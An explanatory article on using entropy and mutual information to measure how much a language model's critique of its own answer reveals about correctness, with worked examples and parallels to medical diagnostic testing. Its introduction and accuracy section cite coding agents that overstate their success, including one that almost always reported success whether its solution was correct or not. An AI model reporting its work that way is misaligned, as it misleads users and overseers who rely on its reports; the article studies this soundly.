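# How much a language model's critique of its own answer reveals about whether the answer is correct

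## Self-critique as a noisy signal about correctness

Self-critique is a language model's evaluation of its own answer. In the simplest case, a model writes a program, is asked in a second prompt whether the program is correct, and answers yes or no, usually with some reasons. Developers mostly use these judgments to revise answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a response refined using that feedback. The paper distinguishes this process from generate-and-rank methods, which produce several candidates and use the judgment to pick one without changing it. Self-critique can also be used in training. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) has a single model interleave its reasoning steps with critiques of them, and includes a reward for consistent critiques. All of these uses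 assume that the judgment carries some information about whether the answer is right.

A language model's critique of its own answer may reveal very little about whether the answer is correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a login service. A reviewing agent running on the same model reads the finished patch, calls it "a correct and complete fix" and estimates a 92% chance that it works. Another reviewer, told to look for problems, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. One failure proves little, since a well-calibrated estimate of 92% would still be wrong about one time in twelve. But over 100 tasks, the reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, and only 35% of the patches worked.

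A model's "yes" about its own answer is informative to the extent that it should change a listener's estimate of whether the answer is correct. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as they built software features in stages. The agents' code passed hidden tests of the new behaviour in 50.4% of all stages, and in 52.7% of stages where the agent's own last test run had passed. A test run is more than an opinion because it involves running code, yet a pass raised the chance of success by only about two percentage points. Information theory provides a unit for measuring such changes, and the calculation requires only three numbers.

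### Correctness, verdicts and two kinds of error

Let Q be the correctness of an answer, equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The base rate, p, is the share of answers that are right before any critique. The verdict, σ, is a critique's judgment that the answer is "correct" or "incorrect". A confidence such as 92% can be turned into a verdict by setting a threshold above which the answer is accepted. The evaluator is whatever gives the verdict, which in self-critique is the model that wrote the answer.

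Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then judges each answer:

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (Q = 1) | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Wrong answers (Q = 0) | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is 0.40. The false positive rate, α = P(σ = "correct" | Q = 0), is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, which is 6 of 60, or 0.10. The false negative rate, β = P(σ = "incorrect" | Q = 1), is the share of right answers that it rejects, which is 6 of 40, or 0.15. There are six errors of each kind, but the rates differ because there are fewer right answers than wrong ones.

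Both error rates are calculated along the rows of the table, so they give the chance of a verdict when we already know whether the answer is correct. Someone who has only the verdict needs the columns instead. Of the 40 answers that the evaluator accepts, 34 are right. That share depends on the base rate of correct answers as well as on α and β, so with the same error rates, a "correct" verdict would be less trustworthy on harder questions, where fewer answers are right.

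Some evaluators err mainly by rejecting correct work and others by accepting incorrect work, so a single overall error rate would hide the direction of the mistakes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models that judged feedback on students' programs erred the other way. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback.

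The names of these rates vary because papers differ on which case counts as "positive". In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a false positive is an invalid plan that the verifier accepts, which matches α. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise uses "false negative" for correct code that a model rejects. But papers about finding errors often treat the error as the positive case. *CriticBench* (2024) scores a critique on the responses it correctly classifies as wrong, and *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses models to look for mistakes in data labels, counts the false positives of its error detectors. In that usage, a false positive is a correct item flagged as wrong, which counts toward β.

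Papers also use different symbols for these rates. Here α is always the share of wrong answers accepted, and β is the share of right answers rejected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses q₁ for the chance of judging a right answer correctly, which is 1 − β, and q₀ for the chance of judging a wrong answer correctly, which is 1 − α. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use α for the rate at which a judge detects positive cases and β for the false positive rate, so copying their letters without their definitions will give the wrong result.

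### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Before a fair coin lands, one yes-or-no answer would settle the outcome, and the uncertainty is one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten leaves less to find out, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. Claude Shannon gave the general measure, entropy, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For an event with two outcomes, one of which has probability x, it is

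h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

with h(0) = h(1) = 0.

For an outcome with probability x, −log₂ x is often called its surprise. A certain outcome has zero surprise, an outcome with probability one half has one bit, and an outcome with probability one quarter has two. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For the biased coin, heads has a surprise of 0.152 bits and tails 3.322, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.469 bits. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

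An answer is right with probability p, so the uncertainty about its correctness before the verdict is the binary entropy H(Q) = h(p). For the 100 answers in the table, this is h(0.40) ≈ 0.971 bits, nearly that of a fair coin. If 95% of the answers were right, it would be only 0.286 bits, and even a perfect evaluator could provide no more than that per answer on average.

Shannon set three requirements that only this logarithmic formula meets, up to the choice of unit, which rules out other curves that peak in the middle. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. And if a choice happens in two steps, its uncertainty should equal that of the first step plus that of the second multiplied by how often that step occurs. For example, a choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can start with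 a fair coin toss between the first outcome and the other two. Half the time, a second step then chooses between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The total is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits, the same as the direct calculation over the three outcomes. Shannon himself did not rely on the proof that only this formula works, and thought the definition's real justification lay in its consequences.

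The same weighting gives the uncertainty that remains after a verdict. Take the answers that received "correct", find the share of them that is right, and compute the entropy of that share. Do the same for the answers that received "incorrect". The conditional entropy is the average of the two results, weighted by how often each verdict occurs:

H(Q|σ) = P(σ = "correct") · h(P(Q = 1 | σ = "correct")) + P(σ = "incorrect") · h(P(Q = 1 | σ = "incorrect")).

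Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(Q;σ) = H(Q) − H(Q|σ).

The mutual information between the verdict and correctness is zero when the two are independent, and it reaches H(Q), the entropy of correctness, when the verdict fully determines whether the answer is correct. It is never negative, but it is an average, and a particular verdict can leave a user less certain than before. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and the evaluator rejects ten, five of them right and five wrong. A rejected answer's chance of being right falls from 90% to 50%, which raises its entropy from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. The entropy of each of the 90 accepted answers falls to about 0.31 bits, so the average entropy still falls.

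Shannon worked this out for telegraph-like channels, and one of his examples applies almost unchanged here. A source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. The channel transmits 919 bits of information a second, fewer than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. After each digit arrives, the receiver is 99% sure what was sent, which leaves h(0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits of doubt per digit, or 81 a second. If the noise grows until the received digits are independent of the transmitted ones, half of them will still match by chance. Counting matches would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, but the correct rate is zero, because the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

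In self-critique, the answer's correctness corresponds to the digit sent, and the verdict to the digit received. The channel in the example flips zeros and ones equally often, whereas an evaluator's α and β can differ widely. An engineer can also encode a message to survive the noise, but nobody chooses which of a model's answers will be right, so the base rate is set by the model and the task.

### Why accuracy misleads

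The usual summary of an evaluator is its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the truth. In the table, accuracy is (34 + 54)/100 = 88%. In general, it equals p(1 − β) + (1 − p)(1 − α), so it depends on the base rate p, which the evaluator does not affect, as well as on the evaluator's two error rates.

An evaluator that accepts everything has α = 1 and β = 0, so its accuracy is p. If 95% of the answers are right, it is 95% accurate, but the chance that an answer is right is the same before and after a user hears its verdict. H(Q|σ) is still 0.286 bits, the same as H(Q), so the mutual information is zero. An evaluator that tosses a fair coin would also convey no information, but it would be 50% accurate on the same answers. The evaluator from the table, if it kept its error rates on these answers, would catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, yet its accuracy would be about 85%, lower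 than that of the evaluator that accepts everything.

Some real systems come close to approving every answer they give. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent for business software that almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, suboptimal or incorrect. Approving everything can still look fairly accurate when many of the answers are correct. In the 2023 study of plans, the verifier was right on 61 of 100 plans, but accepting every plan would have been right on 55.

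The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that had to find the 83 safety violations among 1,000 model responses. One judge found 47 of them and was 90% accurate. The other found 63 but raised more false alarms, so it was 85% accurate. Applying the formulas above to their counts gives about 0.08 bits per response for the first judge and 0.10 for the second, so the more accurate judge conveys less information. Conveniently, mutual information also stays the same regardless of which class is called "positive".

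Researchers have tried scores that account for the imbalance between correct and erroneous cases. *Stepwise Think-Critique* takes the harmonic mean of the accuracy on each, because correct cases often dominate. An evaluator that accepts every answer then scores zero, since it gets 100% on correct cases and 0% on erroneous ones. But an evaluator that tosses a coin gets 50% on each, so it scores 50% even though its verdicts carry no information.

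*DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems that combine several language-model agents, uses bits to compare a model's evaluation of its own code with the result of running that code against tests. Tests that are complete and give the same result every time determine Q, so they supply all of H(Q). For the self-evaluation, the paper uses the error rates in the table above as an illustration (α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, at a base rate of 0.40) and calculates how much of the 0.971 bits a verdict with those error rates would supply.

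## Calculating the information in a verdict

With those error rates, the verdict supplies 0.446 of the 0.971 bits, or 46%. The calculation by Yang and colleagues begins with how often each verdict occurs. The evaluator accepts 85% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so

P(σ = "correct") = 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40,

and the remaining 0.60 of the answers receive "incorrect". Once the verdict is known, the chance that the answer is right is:

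P(Q = 1 | σ = "correct") = 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85

P(Q = 1 | σ = "incorrect") = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10.

An accepted answer therefore still has an entropy of h(0.85) ≈ 0.610 bits, and a rejected one h(0.10) ≈ 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy and the mutual information are then:

H(Q|σ) = 0.40 × 0.610 + 0.60 × 0.469 ≈ 0.525 bits

I(Q;σ) = 0.971 − 0.525 = 0.446 bits.

The retained fraction is 0.446 / 0.971 ≈ 46%.

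The verdicts carry no more information than this, even though 88% of them are right, because nobody can tell which ones are wrong, as in Shannon's noisy channel. Fano's inequality, a standard result that the paper also uses, converts the remaining entropy into a minimum error rate. With 0.525 bits left, anyone who uses the verdicts to guess which answers are right must be wrong at least 11.9% of the time. Believing every verdict gives an error rate of 12%, so a cleverer reading of them could barely lower that rate.

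Although these error rates are only illustrative, the paper then uses 46% as the figure for self-critique in general, alongside 75–85% for specialised verifier models and 100% for running the code. The arithmetic is correct, but 46% applies to a real model only if that model's error rates and base rate are close to the assumed ones.

### A shorter formula

Mutual information is symmetric: on average, a verdict gives as much information about correctness as correctness gives about the verdict. This allows a shorter calculation that starts from the verdict. Let q be the share of answers that the evaluator accepts,

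q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

Before anyone knows whether an answer is right, the uncertainty about its verdict is h(q). Knowing that the answer is right would still leave h(β) of that uncertainty, because the evaluator rejects right answers with probability β. Knowing that it is wrong would leave h(α). Hence

I(Q;σ) = h(q) − p·h(β) − (1 − p)·h(α).

The two subtracted terms measure noise, the variation in the verdicts that is unrelated to correctness. Medical researchers have used an equivalent formula since 1973, when Metz, Goodenough and Rossmann derived one for evaluating X-ray systems. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022), in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, write it in terms of a test's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the disease. If a right answer counts as having the disease, these are 1 − β, 1 − α and p.

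For the example, the formula gives 0.971 − 0.244 − 0.281 = 0.446 bits, as before. This is a weak check, however, because every number in it already appeared in the longer calculation. The evaluator happens to make six errors of each kind, so it accepts exactly as many answers as are right, and q equals p. A base rate of 0.90 with the same error rates removes the coincidence. Then q = 0.775, and the formula gives

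I(Q;σ) = 0.769 − 0.549 − 0.047 = 0.173 bits.

The longer calculation gives the same result. Since 98.7% of accepted answers and 60% of rejected ones are correct, the verdict reduces the average uncertainty about correctness from 0.469 bits to 0.296, a difference of 0.173 bits.

### When errors lose information

Yang and colleagues prove that an evaluator with two non-zero error rates cannot supply all of H(Q). The proof assumes that α, β and p all lie strictly between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

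P(Q = 1 | σ = "correct") = (1 − β)p / [(1 − β)p + α(1 − p)].

This is above 0 because β is below 1, so the evaluator accepts some right answers. It is below 1 because α is above 0, so some wrong answers are accepted with them. For a rejected answer, the chance is

P(Q = 1 | σ = "incorrect") = βp / [βp + (1 − α)(1 − p)],

which lies strictly between 0 and 1 for the same kind of reason. Entropy is zero only when a probability is 0 or 1, so both verdicts leave some uncertainty. Their weighted average, H(Q|σ), is then positive, and I(Q;σ) = H(Q) − H(Q|σ) must be less than H(Q).

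A verdict loses information even if only one of the evaluator's two error rates is above zero. Suppose the evaluator in the example never rejected a right answer but still accepted 10% of the wrong ones. A rejection would then prove that the answer was wrong. But the evaluator would accept 6 wrong answers along with the 40 right ones, so its verdict would supply only 0.714 bits, or 74% of H(Q).

The proof also depends on its assumption that the error rates are below 1. An evaluator with α = β = 1 accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so a user who reversed its verdicts would know whether each answer was correct, and I(Q;σ) = H(Q). When some answers are right and some are wrong, this equality holds only if the evaluator is always right or always wrong.

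Less extreme evaluators can be reversed too. Swapping the two verdicts changes α to 1 − α and β to 1 − β, and the shorter formula gives the same result because h(x) = h(1 − x). An evaluator with α = 0.90 and β = 0.85 would be right about only 12% of the example's answers, but it would still supply 0.446 bits. The user would have to know to reverse its verdicts, which requires checking them against answers whose correctness is already known. Mutual information alone does not show which way to read a verdict, so reports should include the error rates too.

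### The comparison with running the code

In the paper, self-evaluation provides 0.446 bits of information about a program's quality, Q, compared with the full 0.971 bits from execution feedback. Q equals 1 exactly when the program runs without error and passes every test. The execution report records both facts, so it determines Q, and the information it provides, I, equals the entropy H(Q).

Yang and colleagues consider the tests complete and repeatable on their programming and function-calling benchmarks, where an answer counts as correct if it passes the tests. They also say that the guarantee does not hold when the tests are incomplete.

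Outside a benchmark, a correct program is usually one that does what its user wanted. A program can pass its tests and still fail by that standard, as those written by the coding agents in *FeatureArc* often did. The tests then have an α above zero, so the calculation for a fallible evaluator also applies to them. Running good tests may well be far more informative than asking the model, but comparing 100% with 46% doesn't show by how much, because the first figure is true by definition and the second rests on assumed error rates.

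### How much one verdict tells

The figure of 0.446 bits is an average over both verdicts. There are two common ways to measure how informative a single critique is.

The entropy drop is the uncertainty before the verdict minus the uncertainty after it. For a verdict of "correct", the drop is 0.971 − 0.610 = 0.361 bits, and for "incorrect" it is 0.971 − 0.469 = 0.502 bits.

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verdict moves the probabilities. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains it as the expected fall in surprise, calculated with the updated probabilities. After a "correct" verdict, the surprise of finding that the answer is right falls by 1.087 bits, and the surprise of finding that it is wrong rises by 2 bits. These outcomes now have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, so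 the relative entropy is

0.85 × 1.087 − 0.15 × 2 ≈ 0.624 bits.

For "incorrect", it is 0.90 × 0.585 − 0.10 × 2 ≈ 0.326 bits.

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| Chance that the answer is right | 40% → 85% | 40% → 10% | |
| Entropy drop (bits) | 0.361 | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| Relative entropy (bits) | 0.624 | 0.326 | 0.446 |

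The two measures have the same average, but they rank the verdicts in opposite order. "Incorrect" leaves the user more certain, because a 10% chance of being right is closer to certainty than an 85% chance. "Correct" changes the user's view more, from thinking the answer is probably wrong to thinking it is probably right.

Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, prove that both measures always average to the mutual information. For a yes-or-no question such as correctness, the reason is easy to see. For any verdict, relative entropy exceeds the entropy drop by

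[P(Q = 1 | σ) − p] × log₂[(1 − p)/p].

The first factor is the change in the chance that the answer is right. Its average is zero when each verdict is weighted by how often it occurs, so the two measures have the same average. The logarithm is zero when p = 0.5, so the measures agree on every verdict at that base rate. They can disagree sharply when most answers are right. At a base rate of 0.90, a rejection by the same evaluator lowers the chance that the answer is right to 60%. The entropy drop is then −0.502 bits, because the user has become less certain, while the relative entropy is 0.449 bits. An acceptance has an entropy drop of 0.370 bits but a relative entropy of only 0.093 bits, because the user already expected the answer to be right.

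Kirsch and Gal call the entropy drop "information gain" and relative entropy "surprise", but they point to a paper that calls relative entropy "information gain". A number of bits reported for a single verdict is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it.

### The dispute in medical testing

A diagnostic test, like a critique, gives a fallible result about a hidden state, and in 1971 Good and Card described patient and doctor as a communication channel. An example from Benish gives a sense of how much information a useful test supplies. In a study of 1,057 patients, 190 were diagnosed with a blood clot in a deep vein. A blood test was positive for 157 of those 190 patients and for 261 of the other 867. The test removed 0.125 of the 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, or about 18%. Adding a risk score based on the patient's history and examination raised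 the total to 29%. The 46% assumed for self-critique is generous compared with these figures.

In *Knowing for the Sake of Knowing* (1990), Asch, Patton and Hershey argued that patients may value a test result even if it will not change their treatment. They objected to measuring that value by the drop in entropy. Their example, as Casagrande and colleagues recount it, was a positive result that raises the probability of disease from 10% to 90%. The entropy is 0.469 bits both before and after, so the drop is zero, although few patients would say they had learned nothing. Asch and colleagues proposed using the change in probability instead, which is 80 percentage points in this example.

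George Diamond, who had used mutual information to evaluate exercise electrocardiograms, replied that the example showed "a failure to appreciate what the theory is about". Asch and colleagues answered in 1991 with *Prognostic Information versus Accuracy*. The example doesn't undermine mutual information, which averages over all the results a test can give. A drop of zero correctly measures how much more certain the patient has become, but it is a poor measure of how much the patient has learned, which is what Asch and colleagues wanted to know.

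*Exploring A New Best Information Algorithm for Iliad*, by Guo, Lincoln and colleagues, proposes a fix to the entropy drop for Iliad, a program that advises on diagnosis. When a probability crosses 50%, the revised measure adds the rise in entropy before 50% to the fall after it, so a move from 10% to 90% provides 1.06 bits. Six physicians judged which algorithm suggested the best next step at 18 points in three lung cases. They preferred both the revised measure and the simple change in probability to Iliad's existing method, with no significant difference between the two. However, the revised measure no longer averages to the mutual information. In the self-critique example, it gives 0.419 bits for "correct" and 0.502 for "incorrect". Weighted by how often each verdict occurs, these average 0.469 bits instead of 0.446.

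Relative entropy avoids that problem, assigning 2.54 bits to the move from 10% to 90%. *Relative Entropy as a Measure of Diagnostic Information* (Benish, 1999) proposed it as a replacement for the entropy drop. Benish's later review uses relative entropy for a result already received and mutual information for what a test can be expected to provide. In one of its examples, a screening test raises the probability of disease from 0.5% to 50%. The result provides 2.826 bits of information, even though the patient's uncertainty grows from 0.045 bits to 1 bit.

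Comparing whole tests still requires averaging the information over all possible results, because a test whose positive results are very informative may rarely give one. Krause, in *Information Theory and Medical Decision*, compares two arthritis tests by the relative entropy of a positive result on each, 1.5 bits against 0.68, which leaves out how often each test comes back positive. Similarly, a model whose rejections are nearly conclusive supplies little information on average if it rarely rejects an answer.

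The relative entropies of successive results do not sum to the relative entropy of the overall change, which is a drawback when a model critiques an answer more than once. Benish describes a patient whose probability of cancer rises from 5% to 30% after screening and falls to 1% after a more definitive test. The two steps have relative entropies of about 0.47 and 0.45 bits, but the overall change from 5% to 1% has only 0.036. Reductions in entropy do sum to the overall reduction, at −0.59 and 0.80 bits for a total of 0.21, but the screening result then counts as negative information.

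No measure avoids both difficulties. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018), a paper on how nerve cells encode what an animal senses, reviews four candidates. Among the measures that average to mutual information, relative entropy is the only one that is never negative, and the entropy drop is the only one that is fully additive. Any weighted mixture of the two also has the right average, so there are infinitely many such measures, and Bezzi concludes that the choice should depend on the question. For a single critique, it is simpler to report the two probabilities used to calculate all these measures: the answer had a 40% chance of being right before the verdict and has an 85% chance after it.

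## How the two error rates limit the retained fraction

The retained fraction depends on the base rate as well as on the error rates, but the error rates alone set a ceiling on it. The ceiling is the evaluator's discrimination,

J = 1 − α − β,

which is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the evaluator in the example, J = 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. Medical researchers call this number Youden's index. As *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) explains, it is 1 for a perfect test and −1 for a test that is always wrong. It is 0, which is also the threshold for learning from noisy rewards, when a positive result is equally likely with and without the disease. Reversing an evaluator's verdicts changes the sign of J but not the mutual information, so it is enough to consider J ≥ 0. The bound is then

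I(Q;σ) ≤ J·H(Q).

### Why the ceiling is J

The proof replaces the evaluator with a device that has the same error rates. With probability J, the device reports the truth. Otherwise it ignores the answer and tosses a biased coin, which gives "correct" with probability α/(α + β) and "incorrect" with probability β/(α + β). It tosses the coin with probability 1 − J = α + β, so it accepts a wrong answer with probability (α + β) × α/(α + β) = α and, similarly, rejects a right answer with probability β.

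For the 100 answers in the example, such a device would on average report the truth about 75 and toss the coin for the other 25, of which 10 are right and 15 wrong. The coin gives "correct" 40% of the time, so the device rejects 6 of the 10 right answers and accepts 6 of the 15 wrong ones, the same number of each error as before. The other 13 tosses match the truth by luck.

Now suppose a light comes on whenever the device tosses the coin. A user can always ignore the light, so adding it cannot reduce the information available. When the light is on, the verdict is worthless, and when it is off, the verdict settles the matter. The light by itself carries no information about correctness, because the device decides whether to toss the coin without regard to the answer. Together, the verdict and the light therefore supply

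J·H(Q) + (1 − J)·0 = J·H(Q),

and the verdict alone cannot supply more. In the example, the ceiling is 0.75 × 0.971 = 0.728 bits, while the verdict alone supplies 0.446. The difference of 0.283 bits is what it would be worth to know which verdicts came from the coin.

Engineers call a channel with such a light an erasure channel because it either delivers a digit intact or signals that the digit was lost. *Bipartite Bound Information Exists* (2026) proves the equality in a more general form. If a channel erases a share ε of its inputs at random, its output keeps exactly a fraction 1 − ε of the information that the input carried about anything else.

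The device is only a mathematical equivalent. A language model does not toss coins, and its mistakes may well be concentrated on harder questions. The proof still holds because the mutual information between a verdict and correctness depends only on p, α and β, not on how the errors arise.

No other device of this kind would give a lower ceiling. Whatever the answer, the evaluator returns "correct" with probability at least α and "incorrect" with probability at least β, so a coin that ignores the answer can produce at most a fraction α + β of its verdicts. *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures* (Makur and Singh, 2023) studies the same quantity for channels with any number of inputs and outputs. The quantity is the sum of each output's smallest probability across the inputs. It is also the largest erasure probability at which an erasure channel can still imitate the original channel.

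When a verdict passes through a second fallible step, the J values of the two steps multiply. Suppose a program extracts the verdict from a model's written critique and misreads 5% of the verdicts in each direction, so that its J is 0.90. The combined J is then 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, with error rates of α = 0.14 and β = 0.185, and the retained fraction falls from 46% to 36%. For larger channels, Makur and Singh show that the product is an upper limit on the combined value.

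### When a verdict comes close to the ceiling

The retained fraction can come close to J if the evaluator has no false positives and very few answers are right. Nearly all the uncertainty is then about which answers are right, and the evaluator identifies a share J of those with certainty. The fraction approaches J slowly as right answers become rarer. With α = 0 and β = 0.25, J is again 0.75, and the verdict retains 57% at a base rate of 0.40, 69% when one answer in 100 is right, 71% at one in 1,000, and 73% at one in a million. By symmetry, an evaluator with no false negatives and α = 0.25 retains the same fractions when those shares of answers are wrong instead of right.

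An evaluator that makes both kinds of error cannot get so close. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey contraction coefficients, which measure how much of a difference or of a piece of information can survive a noisy channel. J is one of these, Dobrushin's coefficient, and a theorem by Cohen, Kempermann and Zbăganu shows that it is at least as large as the coefficient for mutual information. The coefficient for mutual information is the largest share of information about anything that can survive the channel at any base rate, so it also caps the retained fraction. For a channel with two inputs and two outputs, *Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018) gives its exact value. In terms of α and β, it is

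[√((1 − α)(1 − β)) − √(αβ)]².

This limit equals J if either error rate is zero and J² if the two rates are equal. For a mediocre evaluator, J² is much lower than J. In the example, the limit is 0.566, so that evaluator can't retain more than 57% at any base rate.

### Bounds from the correlation

Bounds that also use the base rate start from a comparison with an evaluator whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In the example, 40% of the answers are right and the evaluator accepts 40% of all answers, so an unrelated evaluator would accept 16 right answers out of 100. The actual evaluator accepts 34, which is 18 more. Each of the other three cells of the table also differs by 18 from what chance would give, because the totals are fixed. In general, every cell's probability differs from chance by

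c = p(1 − p)J.

The correlation between the verdict and correctness, φ, follows from this difference:

φ = c / √[p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)] = J·√[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))],

where q is again the share of answers that the evaluator accepts. In the example q equals p, so φ = J = 0.75.

Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio, namely each cell's actual probability divided by its probability under chance. The logarithm curves downward, so the average of the logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average ratio is 1 plus the sum, over the four cells, of c² divided by the cell's probability under chance. That sum simplifies to φ², hence

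I(Q;σ) ≤ log₂(1 + φ²).

A lower bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result: the relative entropy between two distributions, in bits, is at least 2/ln 2 times the square of their total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the actual table and the chance table. Their four cells each differ by c, so the distance is 2c and

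I(Q;σ) ≥ 8c²/ln 2 = 8p²(1 − p)²J²/ln 2.

In the example, the two bounds are 0.374 and 0.644 bits, and the actual value is 0.446 bits. The exact contraction coefficient gives a tighter upper limit here, 0.566 × 0.971 = 0.549 bits, but it requires both error rates. The correlation bound requires only φ, which machine-learning papers often report as the Matthews correlation coefficient.

Both bounds become loose when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.05, the verdict provides 0.102 bits of information. The lower bound is 0.015 bits, and the upper bound is 0.293 bits, which is more than the initial uncertainty of 0.286 bits.

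### Why the first few errors cost most

The next table shows evaluators with equal error rates (α = β) at a base rate of 0.40.

| Each error rate | J | Stricter limit, J² | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 96% | 92% |
| 3% | 0.94 | 88% | 80% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 81% | 71% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 64% | 53% |
| 15% | 0.70 | 49% | 39% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 36% | 28% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 16% | 12% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 4% | 3% |

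Raising the error rate from 0% to 5% destroys 29% of the information, while raising it from 15% to 20% destroys only another 11%. When errors are rare, each one removes more information because it casts doubt on many correct verdicts. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred verdicts contain one mistake on average but together lose 8.0 of their 97.1 bits. At an error rate of 20%, the user already distrusts every verdict, and one more mistake per hundred removes only about 1.9 bits.

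The shorter formula shows the same thing. With equal error rates ε, it becomes I(Q;σ) = h(q) − h(ε). Because q barely changes as ε grows, the information falls at roughly the slope of h(ε), which is log₂[(1 − ε)/ε]. This slope grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and is 2 at an error rate of 20% and zero at 50%.

These figures suggest that high retained fractions require low error rates. At a base rate of 0.40, an evaluator with equal error rates would need each rate to be between about 2% and 4% to reach the 75–85% that Yang and colleagues give for verifier models. An evaluator that never accepted a wrong answer could reach 75% while rejecting almost 12% of the right ones. The ceiling J alone is a much looser limit, since it rules out 75% only when α + β exceeds 25%.

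At the bottom of the table, the retained fraction falls with the square of J. Halving J from 0.40 to 0.20 cuts it from 11.7% to 2.9%, about a quarter. When J is small, an acceptance slightly raises the chance that the answer is right, and a rejection slightly lowers it. Over such a short range, the entropy curve is almost a straight line. On a straight line the gains and losses in entropy would cancel exactly, because the average chance of being right is still p. Only the bend in the curve leaves anything over, and its effect grows with the square of the shift. Working this out gives

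I(Q;σ) ≈ φ²/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72φ²

for small J. With error rates of 40%, the approximation gives 0.0277 bits and the exact value is 0.0279.

Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate the gap between the coefficients with equal error rates ε, where Dobrushin's coefficient is |1 − 2ε| and the one for mutual information is (1 − 2ε)². A weak evaluator is therefore much less informative than its J suggests. One that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.20 but removes only about 3% of the uncertainty.

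### The same error rates at different base rates

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, the retained fraction hardly changes when right and wrong answers are both common. It is 45% at a base rate of 0.30, 46% at 0.50 and 44% at 0.70. It falls to 35% when 5% of answers are right, and to 33% when 95% are. The information in bits falls much further, from 0.459 at a base rate of 0.50 to 0.102 and 0.093 at those two extremes, because there is less uncertainty to remove.

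When right answers are rare, many of the answers the evaluator accepts are wrong. At a base rate of 0.05, acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right only to 31%. At a base rate of 0.95, rejections are unreliable instead, since 76% of the rejected answers are right.

The loss becomes severe when right answers are very rare, unless α is zero. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that when an answer is right, the average change in the logarithm of its odds equals a relative entropy: the divergence of the verdict probabilities for right answers from those for wrong answers. In the example this is

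0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.10) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.90) ≈ 2.24 bits.

The mutual information is at most p times this number, or 2.24 bits per right answer. But the entropy per right answer keeps growing as right answers become rarer. If one answer in 1,000 is right, that entropy is 11.4 bits, and the retained fraction is 20%. An evaluator with the same J but no false positives would retain 71%, as calculated above. With no false positives, the relative entropy is infinite and doesn't limit the mutual information.

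A retained fraction measured on one set of questions therefore doesn't carry over to a much easier or harder set, even if the error rates stay the same. Medical researchers met this problem early. Casagrande and colleagues credit Diamond's group with recognising that mutual information depends on how common the disease is. The group solved this by averaging mutual information over every possible prevalence. For the example's error rates, that average is 0.31 bits, or 43% of the average entropy of 0.72 bits. Averaging is a fair way to compare evaluators, but it gives base rates that a user may never encounter as much weight as the others.

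Another way to remove the base rate is to take the most favourable one. Benish defines the channel capacity of a test as the highest mutual information it can supply across all pretest probabilities. To find it for an evaluator, set the derivative of the shorter formula with respect to p to zero:

J·log₂[(1 − q)/q] = h(β) − h(α).

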